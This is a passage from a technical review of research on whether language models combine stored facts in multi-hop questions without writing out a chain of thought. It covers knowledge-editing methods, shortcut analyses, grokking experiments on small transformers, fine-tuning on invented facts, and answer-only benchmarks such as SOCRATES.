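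The evaluation included only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model knew. GPT-2 got only about 38% right on both kinds of composition after ROME, and 17% and 14% after MEND. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave the best results overall, but it leaves the stored fact unchanged.

They examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5–27% of cases. In the rest, the models said something like "unknown", named a wrong entity or produced unrelated text. These failures came from all six kinds of test, but if memorised answers were the main obstacle, we would expect the old answer far more often.

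### Was the whole answer stored separately?

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for memorised answers more directly. Suppose a model has stored the fact that the next Olympic Games are in Japan, and also a direct association between the Games and Asia. If an edit changes the host country to France, that association may still lead the model to name Asia as the host continent.

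In more than two thirds of 3,000 MQuAKE chains, the first entity and the final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. For example, a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO connects "Twitter" to "United States of America", and these two terms appeared together more than 35,000 times. Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of failed edits to shortcuts, which link the first entity directly to the answer. These failures usually involved pairs that appeared together more often, and erasing neurons linked to the shortcuts significantly reduced them.

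The evidence from neurons is less convincing on its own. To test whether the model uses the same mechanism for a multi-hop question as for its single hops, the team measured how many of the neurons important for the single hops were also important for the whole question. For GPT-J's latent answers, the overlap was 2.9% when the first entity and the answer often appeared together and 3.4% when they rarely did. This difference is in the expected direction but small, and the low overlaps make the measure hard to interpret.

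If the model still gives the old answer after an edit, that doesn't prove it stored the whole answer, either. It might have a second copy of the old fact, perhaps in another layer, and compose its answer from that. In the Olympics example, it would retrieve Japan from the surviving copy and then correctly work out that Japan is in Asia.

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), GPT-2 and TinyLlama answered some multi-hop questions correctly after the wording of the first hop had been deleted from the prompt, rather like completing "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin". This seems to favour shortcuts, and *Layer-Order Inversion* uses it to argue against strictly sequential hops, citing it as evidence that models can still answer certain multi-hop questions after losing the first-hop knowledge. However, the deletion didn't change the models' weights, so they still had the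 stored fact about the state and might have used it without being asked to.

In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues selected questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even when the first relation was removed, which other researchers often discard as shortcuts. They then used AlphaEdit to change the first-hop fact. In about 65% of cases, the model gave the new answer to the full question, which a fixed link between the first entity and the old answer would not produce. AlphaEdit changes how the model represents the first entity, so it might also disrupt a direct association between that entity and the old answer. Even so, the result suggests that deleting words from a question is a poor way to identify shortcuts, and that filters based on this method discard many answers that depend on the bridge entity.

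### Was the edit in the wrong layer?

If layer order matters, an edit should work for some hops and not for others. An edit to an early layer may fail on the second hop because the model has not yet identified the bridge entity that should trigger the edit. The first hop may be unaffected by an edit to a late layer, since the model has already used the old fact by then.

The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions by which fact was edited. ROME and AlphaEdit change early layers, and a method called WISE changes a late one. The figures for ROME and WISE come from Yao and colleagues, and those for AlphaEdit come from Shi. Their tests differ, so the figures are best compared within each row.

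| Method | Model | First hop edited | Second hop edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early) | Llama 3 8B | 17% | 8% |
| ROME (early) | Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 8% |
| AlphaEdit (early) | Llama 3 8B | 30% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit (early) | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 9% |
| WISE (late) | Llama 3 8B | 50% | 67% |
| WISE (late) | Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 34% |

All six rows fit the prediction. WISE's advantage on the second hop is the less informative half, because the answer there is the object that the edit trained the model to output. The early methods do worse on the second hop despite that help. Damage to the model's other knowledge can't explain AlphaEdit's low scores, because in Shi's tests Qwen2.5 retained 98% of similar facts about other subjects.

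The early methods may also have failed because they tie the edit to the pattern that the model produces when the prompt names the subject. A two-hop question only describes the bridge entity instead of naming it, so the resulting pattern may be too different to trigger the edit at any layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* recommends basing edits on more than the named subject for a similar reason. It also points out that editing methods mostly change MLP layers, while attention may hold some of the relevant knowledge.

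IFMET extends MEMIT by editing later layers as well as early ones. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it raised multi-hop accuracy from 10.0% to 36.5% in Llama 3 8B and from 9.6% to 24.5% in Qwen2.5 7B. Either an early edit in the wrong layer or an unedited copy of the old fact in the later layers could explain this gain. IFMET also uses additional prompts, so the choice of layers may not account for all of the gain.

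### Circuit-aware editing

Yao and colleagues named their paper after CaKE, a method meant to teach a model to use a new fact at whatever depth a question requires. They call it circuit-aware because it is based on the pathway, or circuit, they found for two-hop questions. In this circuit, the bridge entity has to appear early and then reach the end of the prompt. When the models answered correctly, Yao and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of the prompt for 68% of questions with Llama 3 8B and 53% with Qwen2.5 7B. For the most persistent failures, the figures were 18% and 19%.

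Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. CaKE fine-tunes all layers on plain statements of the fact and on small invented puzzles. In one puzzle, three people wear different colours, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It must first work out who that is, which pushes the recall of "Japan" into later layers. In another, Japan is the bridge entity. A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions the person's country.

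On a revised MQuAKE set, CaKE scored 57.1% with Llama 3 8B and 63.1% with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 24.6% and 25.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was smaller with Llama 3 70B, where CaKE scored 63.3% and fine-tuning scored 50.2%.

But many MQuAKE questions do not require the model to build on the new fact. Shi pointed out that in 241 of 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5, the correct answer is an object that the edit itself taught the model. These cases are more like the "Houston" edit in our example than the "Atlanta" one. Ordinary fine-tuning already produced correct answers to 81–89% of such questions.

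Shi therefore collected 213 questions in which the new object is only a bridge. On these, CaKE scored 27%, 34% and 31% with three models, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% with each. Before editing, the models answered 51–54% of the same chains correctly. CaKE's puzzles evidently improved its overall score without making the new facts more useful as bridges.

*K-Edit* (2025) had more success with a different kind of extra training material. It edits facts related to the change along with the changed fact, so the benefit could come from storing the links that the test questions need. To check, the researchers left out the link each question tested. When only one hop had been edited, the omission changed accuracy by 2.8%, so most of the benefit did not come from storing that link.

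### Putting the right bridge entity in place

Shi then examined why the fine-tuned models failed. In 25–56% of their errors on the 213 questions, they answered with the new bridge entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. The models could output the new fact, but the hidden state at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person often still resembled the old entity more than the new one. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, it was closer to the new entity in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit.

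Replacing that hidden state with the original model's representation of the new entity fixed many failures. Across the editing methods Shi compared this way, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, and reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. This is strong evidence against a separately stored answer as the main explanation, because such an answer would not depend on the bridge entity. The results are easier to explain if the second hop worked but still received the old first-hop result.

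Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right bridge representation by itself. It minimises

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is lower when the model predicts the new fact more confidently, and w sets the weight of the other terms. L_keep discourages changes to other subjects. The main addition is

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the hidden state at a phrase describing the bridge entity and e is the original model's hidden state when it reads the entity's name in "This is about Japan". The loss is zero when the two are identical.

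LEGIBLE scored 71%, 62% and 63% on the 213 questions, better than the models did with facts learned in their original training. Training h towards a representation that makes the model output the entity's name gave only 22–23%, so it matters how the model represents the entity, not just whether it can output the name. The improvement also does not depend on repeating the test wording, since Qwen2.5 still scored 69% on questions that contained none of the phrases used in training.

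These results show that the models can use a suitable bridge entity, but LEGIBLE is designed to supply one, so they don't show how often the models produce one unaided. In another experiment, which bears more closely on that question, Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on true facts it already knew, then tested it on 203 two-hop questions whose second hops were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 57%. Some failures on ordinary facts may therefore have the same cause as failed edits: the model can state the first fact but does not represent its object in a form that the second hop can use.

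## Training models on invented facts

When researchers train a model on invented facts, they know everything its training data contains about those facts, because they wrote it. Editing a stored fact can't fully settle whether a model had memorised the whole answer, since nobody can check all of its training data. Suppose researchers train a model on one document in which Russ is married to Hay and another in which Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model can't have memorised the birthplace of Russ's spouse during pretraining, because no web page contained it.

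Some researchers train a small network from scratch on strings of symbols, so that they control every fact it learns. Others fine-tune a pretrained model on English sentences about made-up people. Both approaches are somewhat unrealistic. Real facts usually appear in training data in many wordings and alongside related facts, but invented ones appear in a narrow set of sentences during a short burst of training, or in a single fixed format. If a model fails to combine two invented facts, the reason may be how it learned them.

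### Composition long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer on randomly generated facts involving 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it by a different relation to a randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation was one token, and a two-hop question consisted of a starting entity followed by two relations.

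The network learned all 40,000 facts individually. Training also included two-hop questions and answers that used 95% of the facts (the practised facts) but not the remaining 2,000 (the unpractised facts). One run had 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact, or about 274,000 in total.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had mostly memorised them. Its accuracy on new two-hop questions about practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. The team kept training it on the same data, and accuracy on the new questions slowly rose to almost 100%, which took around 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. When a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, researchers call it grokking.

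The high score is also evidence against additive recall, which most experiments on real facts can't rule out. In a web of this size, each relation leads to about 190 different entities. Suppose the network found the bridge entity, then gave equal support to the 20 entities that the bridge entity's facts lead to and to every entity the second relation leads to. The right answer would get support from both sources, but so would nearly two others on average, and the network would be right less than half the time. Near-perfect accuracy therefore requires something closer to a lookup.

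Using the logit lens and patching, Wang and colleagues found that the network split the task at layer 5. The lower layers retrieved the bridge entity from the starting entity and the first relation, and the upper layers combined it with the second relation to retrieve the answer. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but its hidden state had very little effect on the answer. That effect grew as the network learned to answer new questions. A researcher who only read the hidden states could therefore have concluded that the network was composing facts while it was still mostly producing memorised answers.

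Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Memorising requires an entry for each of the 40,000 single facts and 274,000 two-hop answers. Composing requires at most 80,000 entries, with one copy of the single facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Their training procedure included weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking faster. More two-hop questions per fact also made it faster, and with 18 per fact the network scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities without changing the number of questions per fact had no such effect. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

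The network never learned to join two facts it had not practised combining. Its accuracy on those questions was still zero after 2 million training steps, even though it correctly identified the bridge entity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers lacked a second copy of these facts because training had never required those layers to use them.

The network's success on a comparison task supports this explanation. It could compare two entities, for example by age, even when the facts were unpractised. It could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of either fact. The difficulty seems to lie in using facts in sequence rather than in using two at once.

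### Practice matters for the second hop

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both hops were practised or both were unpractised. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses nearly the same set-up but adds questions that combine a practised hop with an unpractised one, in either order, making four kinds of new question. The table shows the results for an ordinary 8-layer network, trained for 3.5 million steps, and for a looped network.

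| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near zero | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero | 84% |

The ordinary network could answer questions with an unpractised first hop, though it learned to do so later than it learned to answer questions with two practised hops. A patching test suggests why. The team took a two-hop question from the training data and replaced the layer 5 hidden state that represented the bridge entity with one from a single fact about a different subject that led to the same entity. In the Dallas question, this would be like taking "Texas" from a fact about El Paso. If the answer stays correct, the network represents Texas in a compatible way whichever city it started from.

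Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from practised facts stopped causing errors as the network learned to answer new questions about those facts. Replacements from unpractised facts stopped causing errors later, as the network learned to answer questions whose first hop was unpractised. The timing alone doesn't prove that shared representations caused the improvement, but replacing the hidden state at layer 5 with noise lowered accuracy, so the network did depend on that state.

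The second hop is harder because learning single facts does not teach the upper layers to look facts up. When the network learns that the capital of Texas is Austin, the prompt contains both "Texas" and the relation, so the lower layers can retrieve Austin by layer 5. The upper layers only learn to turn the representation of Austin into the output "Austin". In the Dallas question, the upper layers receive Texas and have to retrieve Austin themselves.

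Two results fit this account. A linear transformation of the hidden state at layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. Blocking attention from the relation to the subject in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts. In two-hop questions, blocking attention in the same layers from the second relation to the position that held the bridge entity reduced accuracy almost to zero.

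Both this study and the earlier one by Wang and colleagues hold that the upper layers can't look up facts they haven't practised, but this one also describes what those layers learn to do instead. To test whether the missing practice was the cause, the later team trained layers 6 to 8 to give the object when fed the hidden states that two-hop questions would produce for a subject and a relation. This substantially improved accuracy on both kinds of question that the ordinary network had failed, without any new two-hop examples.

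### Using the same layers twice

A looped network does not need a second copy of each fact. The one in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same weights for its top four layers as for its bottom four, so a fact stored for the first hop is also available for the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers this way let their network use unpractised facts, though it took much longer to learn this than to combine practised ones.

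Besides having the fact stored in the right place, the network must recognise the bridge entity on its second pass. The team therefore compared the hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop question with the hidden state at layer 1 when the prompt names the same entity. Their cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the ordinary one. Because layers 1 and 5 of the looped network share their weights, training had pushed the representation of the unstated entity towards the one formed when the network reads its name.

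Looped networks also worked on English sentences based on real facts from Wikidata. When the second hop was unpractised, they scored 74–79% if the first hop was practised and 62–66% if it was not. But the researchers selected facts around 100 exceptionally well-connected people to include 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a more typical set of questions drawn from Wikipedia.

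Looping may not be enough when two-hop examples are scarce. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained networks on single facts from two separate webs of 500 entities each, but on two-hop examples from only one web, at a rate of two per fact. An ordinary looped network never scored above 1.2% on two-hop questions about the other web.

They therefore built looped networks, called Baton, that convert the first pass's prediction of the bridge entity into a token embedding, the list of numbers a network starts with when it reads the entity's name. The second pass can then treat the entity almost as if the prompt had named it. Two of the three versions correctly answered 98–100% of the questions about the other web.

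*DiscoLoop* (2026) had introduced this kind of conversion and reported gains on two- and three-hop questions. But in Zhang and Chen's tests, DiscoLoop did no better than the ordinary looped network. They suggest that it could copy an answer from the first pass at the final position, so training no longer pushed it to learn a general second lookup.

Most of these small networks learned only to predict the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen show why this difference matters, using two-hop sentences of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c". The word after "a's mother's" is "birthplace", not the mother's name. Training on every token therefore pushes the hidden state at that point to favour a relation, when composition needs it to represent a person. One version of Baton fell from almost 100% accuracy to almost zero when trained this way. When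 Zhang and Chen removed only the training target "birthplace", its accuracy peaked at 81–98% but later fell again.

Another version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that doesn't have to predict the next word. When trained on every token, its accuracy reached 78% on average and then declined, with individual runs ending anywhere from 14% to 86%. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts, but the second hop stopped working. A network designed for composition can therefore lose the ability under the kind of training that language models receive.

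### A remedy without loops

An ordinary network can learn to use unpractised facts if the training data presents them in the right format. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the 8-layer design but also showed each single fact in a second format, where a blank token shifted it to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. After long training, the network answered all the two-hop questions about unpractised facts, whereas it answered almost none without the second format.

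Changing the position was not enough by itself. The network still failed if only unpractised facts appeared in the new format, or if training contained no two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the two groups of facts, so the network learns composition from the practised facts and applies the same second step to unpractised facts that look similar.

Their main experiment used only 200 entities and 20 relations, and they don't expect the exact format to carry over to ordinary language. Still, the experiment shows that a transformer without loops can learn to combine facts it didn't practise combining in training. The second copy is missing because of how the network was built and what data it was trained on, and changing either can help.

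Looping may also help with longer chains. According to Venuto and Venuto, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that looped networks could handle more hops than they had seen in training if they ran through their layers more times when answering.

### Teaching invented people to pretrained models

The small networks had no pretraining. To test whether pretraining makes a difference, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented triplets. Each triplet consisted of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and Showing.

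For 450 triplets, which the paper calls demonstrated, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both latently and with a chain of thought. For the other 243, which were undemonstrated, it included only the single facts. The researchers used the undemonstrated triplets to test whether the models had learned the procedure from the demonstrated ones. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways to help the models learn the fact rather than a particular sentence.

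All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the undemonstrated triplets when they could write out a chain of thought. When they had to answer without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct city, which could have revealed a slight preference for it even when another city ranked first. Both gave it about as much probability as a city taken from another question.

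The researchers then tried two remedies. To put the facts in the right order, they trained roughly the first 12 layers of Llama on facts about spouses and the next 12 on facts about birthplaces, then trained all layers on two-hop questions. They went through these stages twice. The correct answers became slightly more probable, but accuracy remained at chance.

The other remedy rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity in the middle of a two-hop question. It added a training target at layer 10, at the last word of the phrase describing the spouse. In one version, the hidden state there had to decode to "Hay" under the logit lens, and in the other it had to resemble the token embedding of "Hay". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the undemonstrated triplets, and its latent answers did not improve.

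This second result doesn't show whether having the right bridge entities would have been enough, because Llama did not produce them on the test questions. Shi's LEGIBLE, which also trains a hidden state to resemble the bridge entity, succeeded in an easier setting. It applied this training to each new fact it later tested and used entities the model already knew.

### When pretrained models succeed

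Llama did better than chance when both invented facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document. But this is a weak test of composition because, as the paper acknowledges, the model can learn a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing" if one appears shortly before the other. Accuracy fell as the researchers put more facts about other people between the two facts, and reached chance with ten other triplets. Llama also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt stated both facts, but then it didn't have to recall either from its weights.

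The most informative success combined an invented fact with a real one. The team taught Llama facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created that language or when it first appeared. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, a little under a third of the roughly 65% it would have scored if it had combined the facts perfectly.

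The invented names may have made some answers guessable. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland. But her name doesn't suggest a favourite programming language. The overall result is strong evidence that Llama used the bridge entity, but the paper goes further and calls it definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. Additive recall could also have contributed.

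The paper proposes that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is an output, and training rewards a hidden state that makes the model produce that word. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input, and the model has to start a lookup from it. A two-hop question requires the hidden state produced by the first lookup to start the second. If the model represents outputs and inputs in different forms, the second lookup may fail. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as an input.

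The small networks are good evidence for this idea. Looping brings the two forms closer together, and Baton converts one into the other. Shi's results with LEGIBLE on larger models also support it.

The idea alone does not explain why invented facts combine with real ones. "Scala" is also an output when Llama learns about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, yet the second lookup sometimes works. The paper does not explain this difference.

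### What pretraining might supply

Pretraining may have already taught the model how to use facts about familiar things. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with new facts about real cities. In some tests, the new fact is the first hop. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, a model should be able to answer which language people speak in his city. In others, the new fact is the second hop. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, a model should be able to answer who is the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple.

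They divide the work among three groups of components. One group stores the new fact, upstream components turn the prompt into something that can trigger it, and downstream components turn the result into the answer. In the language question, for example, fine-tuning adds the link from John Doe to Tokyo, and downstream components that existed before fine-tuning supply "Japanese".

Feng and colleagues froze some layers of the 32-layer model OLMo-7B during fine-tuning to find out which layers held the useful copies of the new facts. They then ranked the possible answers by probability. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 is first place.

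| Layers kept unchanged | New fact needed for first hop | New fact needed for second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three conditions, the model could recall the new facts individually, so it could store them in either part of the network. But the early layers were important for using a fact in the first hop, and the late layers for using it in the second. This pattern agrees with the results from editing early and late layers, and we would expect it if the model looked up the facts in sequence.

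The success with new second hops is surprising given the results from the small networks. OLMo had not been trained on two-hop questions that used the new facts about mayors, yet the correct name ranked near the top. The test may have been easier than it looks. All the new facts concerned mayors, so a simple link from Tokyo to John Doe would have been enough, even if it didn't depend on the word "mayor". The results were also sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

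### Learning how to use a fact

Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to use facts when their training text contains the consequences of facts they already know. For example, a model that knows someone lives in Tokyo and then reads that the person speaks Japanese could memorise the new sentence or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If it learns the derivation, it can later use the same components to draw similar conclusions about other people.

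This predicts that training order matters, because a model can't derive a consequence from a fact it hasn't learned. To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of several cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If the animal for Tokyo is the tiger, then the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" has the consequence "John Doe wug the tiger". They taught these statements to pretrained models with the facts first, with the consequences first, or with both mixed together. Then they taught the models "dax" facts about new people and tested the corresponding "wug" statements.

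The models learned their training statements whatever order they came in, but they did significantly better on the new people when the facts came first or the statements were mixed. They improved only slightly when the consequences came first. The models tested were OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

They also tried to transfer the ability from one copy of OLMo to another. They took the change in one copy's weights as it learned the consequences after the facts, and added it to a copy that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the correct consequences improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A comparable change from a model that had learned only the consequences improved it to just 8.38. This is good evidence that the transferred change contained a way of using facts. It also contained some memorised answers, since the copy became more likely to give the consequences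 of the original facts too.

In these experiments, only the people differed between training and testing. The second hop, from a city to its animal, stayed the same. The results therefore show that pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, like the small networks, can combine an unpractised first hop with a practised second one.

### How far the explanations carry over

The small networks also help explain why the pretrained models failed with Russ and Hay. Each spouse belonged to only one triplet, so the models never trained on another two-hop question that used the second hop of a test question. There were also only 450 two-hop facts for 1,386 single facts, or about one for every three. Wang and colleagues used over twenty times as many two-hop facts per single fact. We would expect either difference to make the models struggle, so their failure is poor evidence that pretrained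 models can't compose facts.

But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo made some use of unpractised facts about mayors. The bridge entities also differed. The model knew Tokyo and Scala from pretraining and had presumably read each name in many contexts, both as something to predict and as the subject of other facts, so it may represent them consistently enough to use the result of one lookup in another. It had no such experience with Hay as a person. To separate familiarity from practice, researchers could teach a model two new facts joined by a familiar city, without using the second in two-hop questions during training. None of these studies ran that test.

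A familiar fact may not be usable, either. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model can only recall after fine-tuning from those that also support further inferences. How well a linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact supported these inferences than recall was. The inferences followed statistical rules with exceptions, so the result may not apply to two-hop questions.

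The grokking experiments are least realistic in how often they repeat the training data. Wang and colleagues' network needed roughly a thousand passes through its data to reach near-perfect accuracy, while a large model is trained on most of its text far fewer times. Real text also contains fewer two-hop examples per fact than their network needed, if the Wikipedia-based ratio of 0.5 is typical. However, a large model's training text refers to popular entities in many more ways. One sentence may contain "the capital of Texas" and another "the state's capital", and this variety could train the model's upper layers in a way that isolated symbols don't.

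Larger models and more training data may not close the gap quickly on their own. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, only began to answer a very simple latent two-hop question about facts in the prompt. Current commercial models are far more capable than those models or GPT-4o, and the experiments on invented facts don't show what they can do.

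The part of the small-network account most likely to carry over to real models is that knowing a fact does not make it available at every step. A real model could compose some facts but fail to compose others that it recalls equally well, depending on whether its training text used them as second hops. That would help explain the large differences Yang and colleagues found between types of question. To confirm it, researchers would have to count how often a model's training text uses each fact with its subject described instead of named, as in "the capital of the state where she was born". They could do this for an open model like OLMo, whose training text is public, but not for Claude or GPT.

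## Answer-only tests on facts models already know

A model may know two facts separately and still fail to combine them. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap to measure this failure. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, out of those where it answers both single-hop questions correctly. Suppose a model can name the state that contains each of 100 cities, and the capital of each state. If it gets 40 of the 100 answers wrong when asked for the capital of the state that contains each city, its compositionality gap is 40%.

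Researchers need only a model's answers to calculate the gap, so they can test commercial models whose internals they can't inspect. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models, and Khandelwal and Pavlick later tested newer ones on four tasks with 100 examples each. Two tasks linked facts, such as a park's country and that country's capital, and the others involved translation and arithmetic. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but it did not shrink further above 70 billion parameters.

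They also tested reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Writing out the steps therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A model can get right answers through a shortcut, so a low gap doesn't prove that it combined the facts. To measure how well models do without shortcuts, researchers have to choose questions that models can't answer with them.

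### Removing questions that a shortcut could answer

Press and colleagues had asked questions about celebrities that combined facts they expected to rarely appear together in training text, such as a person's country and its calling code. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked this expectation against Dolma, a public collection of training text. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the 8,693 questions, and for 100% of those about capital cities.

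They then built their own set of 7,232 questions, called SOCRATES, and published the work in 2025. Their example of a question to avoid is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. But she is American, so a model could answer correctly without working out the year.

The team removed questions like this one, whose answer has another connection to the first entity. They also removed questions whose first entity gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away its country. Then they searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' training data, which the companies behind most models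 do not publish.

A model might still guess a common answer from the wording, so the team also asked each question with the specific information removed. In the question about the Olympics, for example, they replaced Scarlett Johansson's name with "the person". If a model got both versions right, they left the question out of its score. They also left out questions where the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer or listed several possible answers.

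Their measure, latent composability, is the reverse of the compositionality gap. Among the questions that remain for a given model:

latent composability = (questions with both single hops and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both single hops right)

They tested 41 models. These are the results for the two best:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
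| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions go through a year. The same models would have looked very capable on a set where most questions went through a country, so a single score for "multi-hop ability" means little without knowing the mix of questions. The high scores for countries are less precise because they come from at most 166 questions, most of which ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

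With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% over the whole set, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. An instruction to think step by step "only internally" did not help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% with it.

To check whether the high scores for countries came from shortcuts that the filter missed, Yang and colleagues searched Google for the first entity and the answer of each country question and dropped any pair that appeared together on a web page. In the five models with enough questions left to compare, composability fell by only about 3% of its original value on average, so direct links between the two entities are unlikely to explain the high scores. Additive recall remains possible, because "India" and "national anthem" both point to "Jana Gana Mana" even if the model never looks up the anthem of India.

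Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. That would fit the experiments on small networks, which could use a fact as a second hop only after training on examples that used it that way. Training text probably contains many sentences that mention "the country's anthem" without naming the country, but few that identify a Nobel laureate by somebody else's year of birth. The first hop may also fail more often for years. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, the team could read the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

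Average composability was about three times as high on a comparison set with a similar mix of questions but no filters against shortcuts.

The researchers could search every passage of training text for one model, OLMo 7B. They found 110 two-hop questions where the first entity never appeared with the answer and the model knew both single hops at some point in training. The model answered 13 of them correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both hops, as we would expect if it was combining them. However, this is a generous standard, because the team tested 557 versions of the model saved during training and counted a success at any of them.

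### Linking facts that have nothing to do with each other

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried another way to avoid shortcuts. He used numbers to link facts so unrelated that no ordinary text would connect them. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died:

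Pushkin → 37 → Nebraska → goldenrod

One question linked three facts: Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state to join the Union, and its state flower is the goldenrod. Other questions required adding 1900 to a number to get a year, then naming the winner of a certain award that year. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he did not search training text for pairs such as Pushkin and goldenrod, but it seems unlikely that a model would have memorised a link between those two.

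The models had to answer immediately. The main results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts with filler tokens, which are text with no content placed between the question and the answer. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Two hops, no filler | Three hops, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | 17% | 5% |
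| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro, which was new at the time but is no longer among the strongest models, could evidently link two unrelated facts more than half the time. GPT-4's three-hop score was no higher than guessing could produce, and Opus 4's was only slightly higher. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so progress was not steady.

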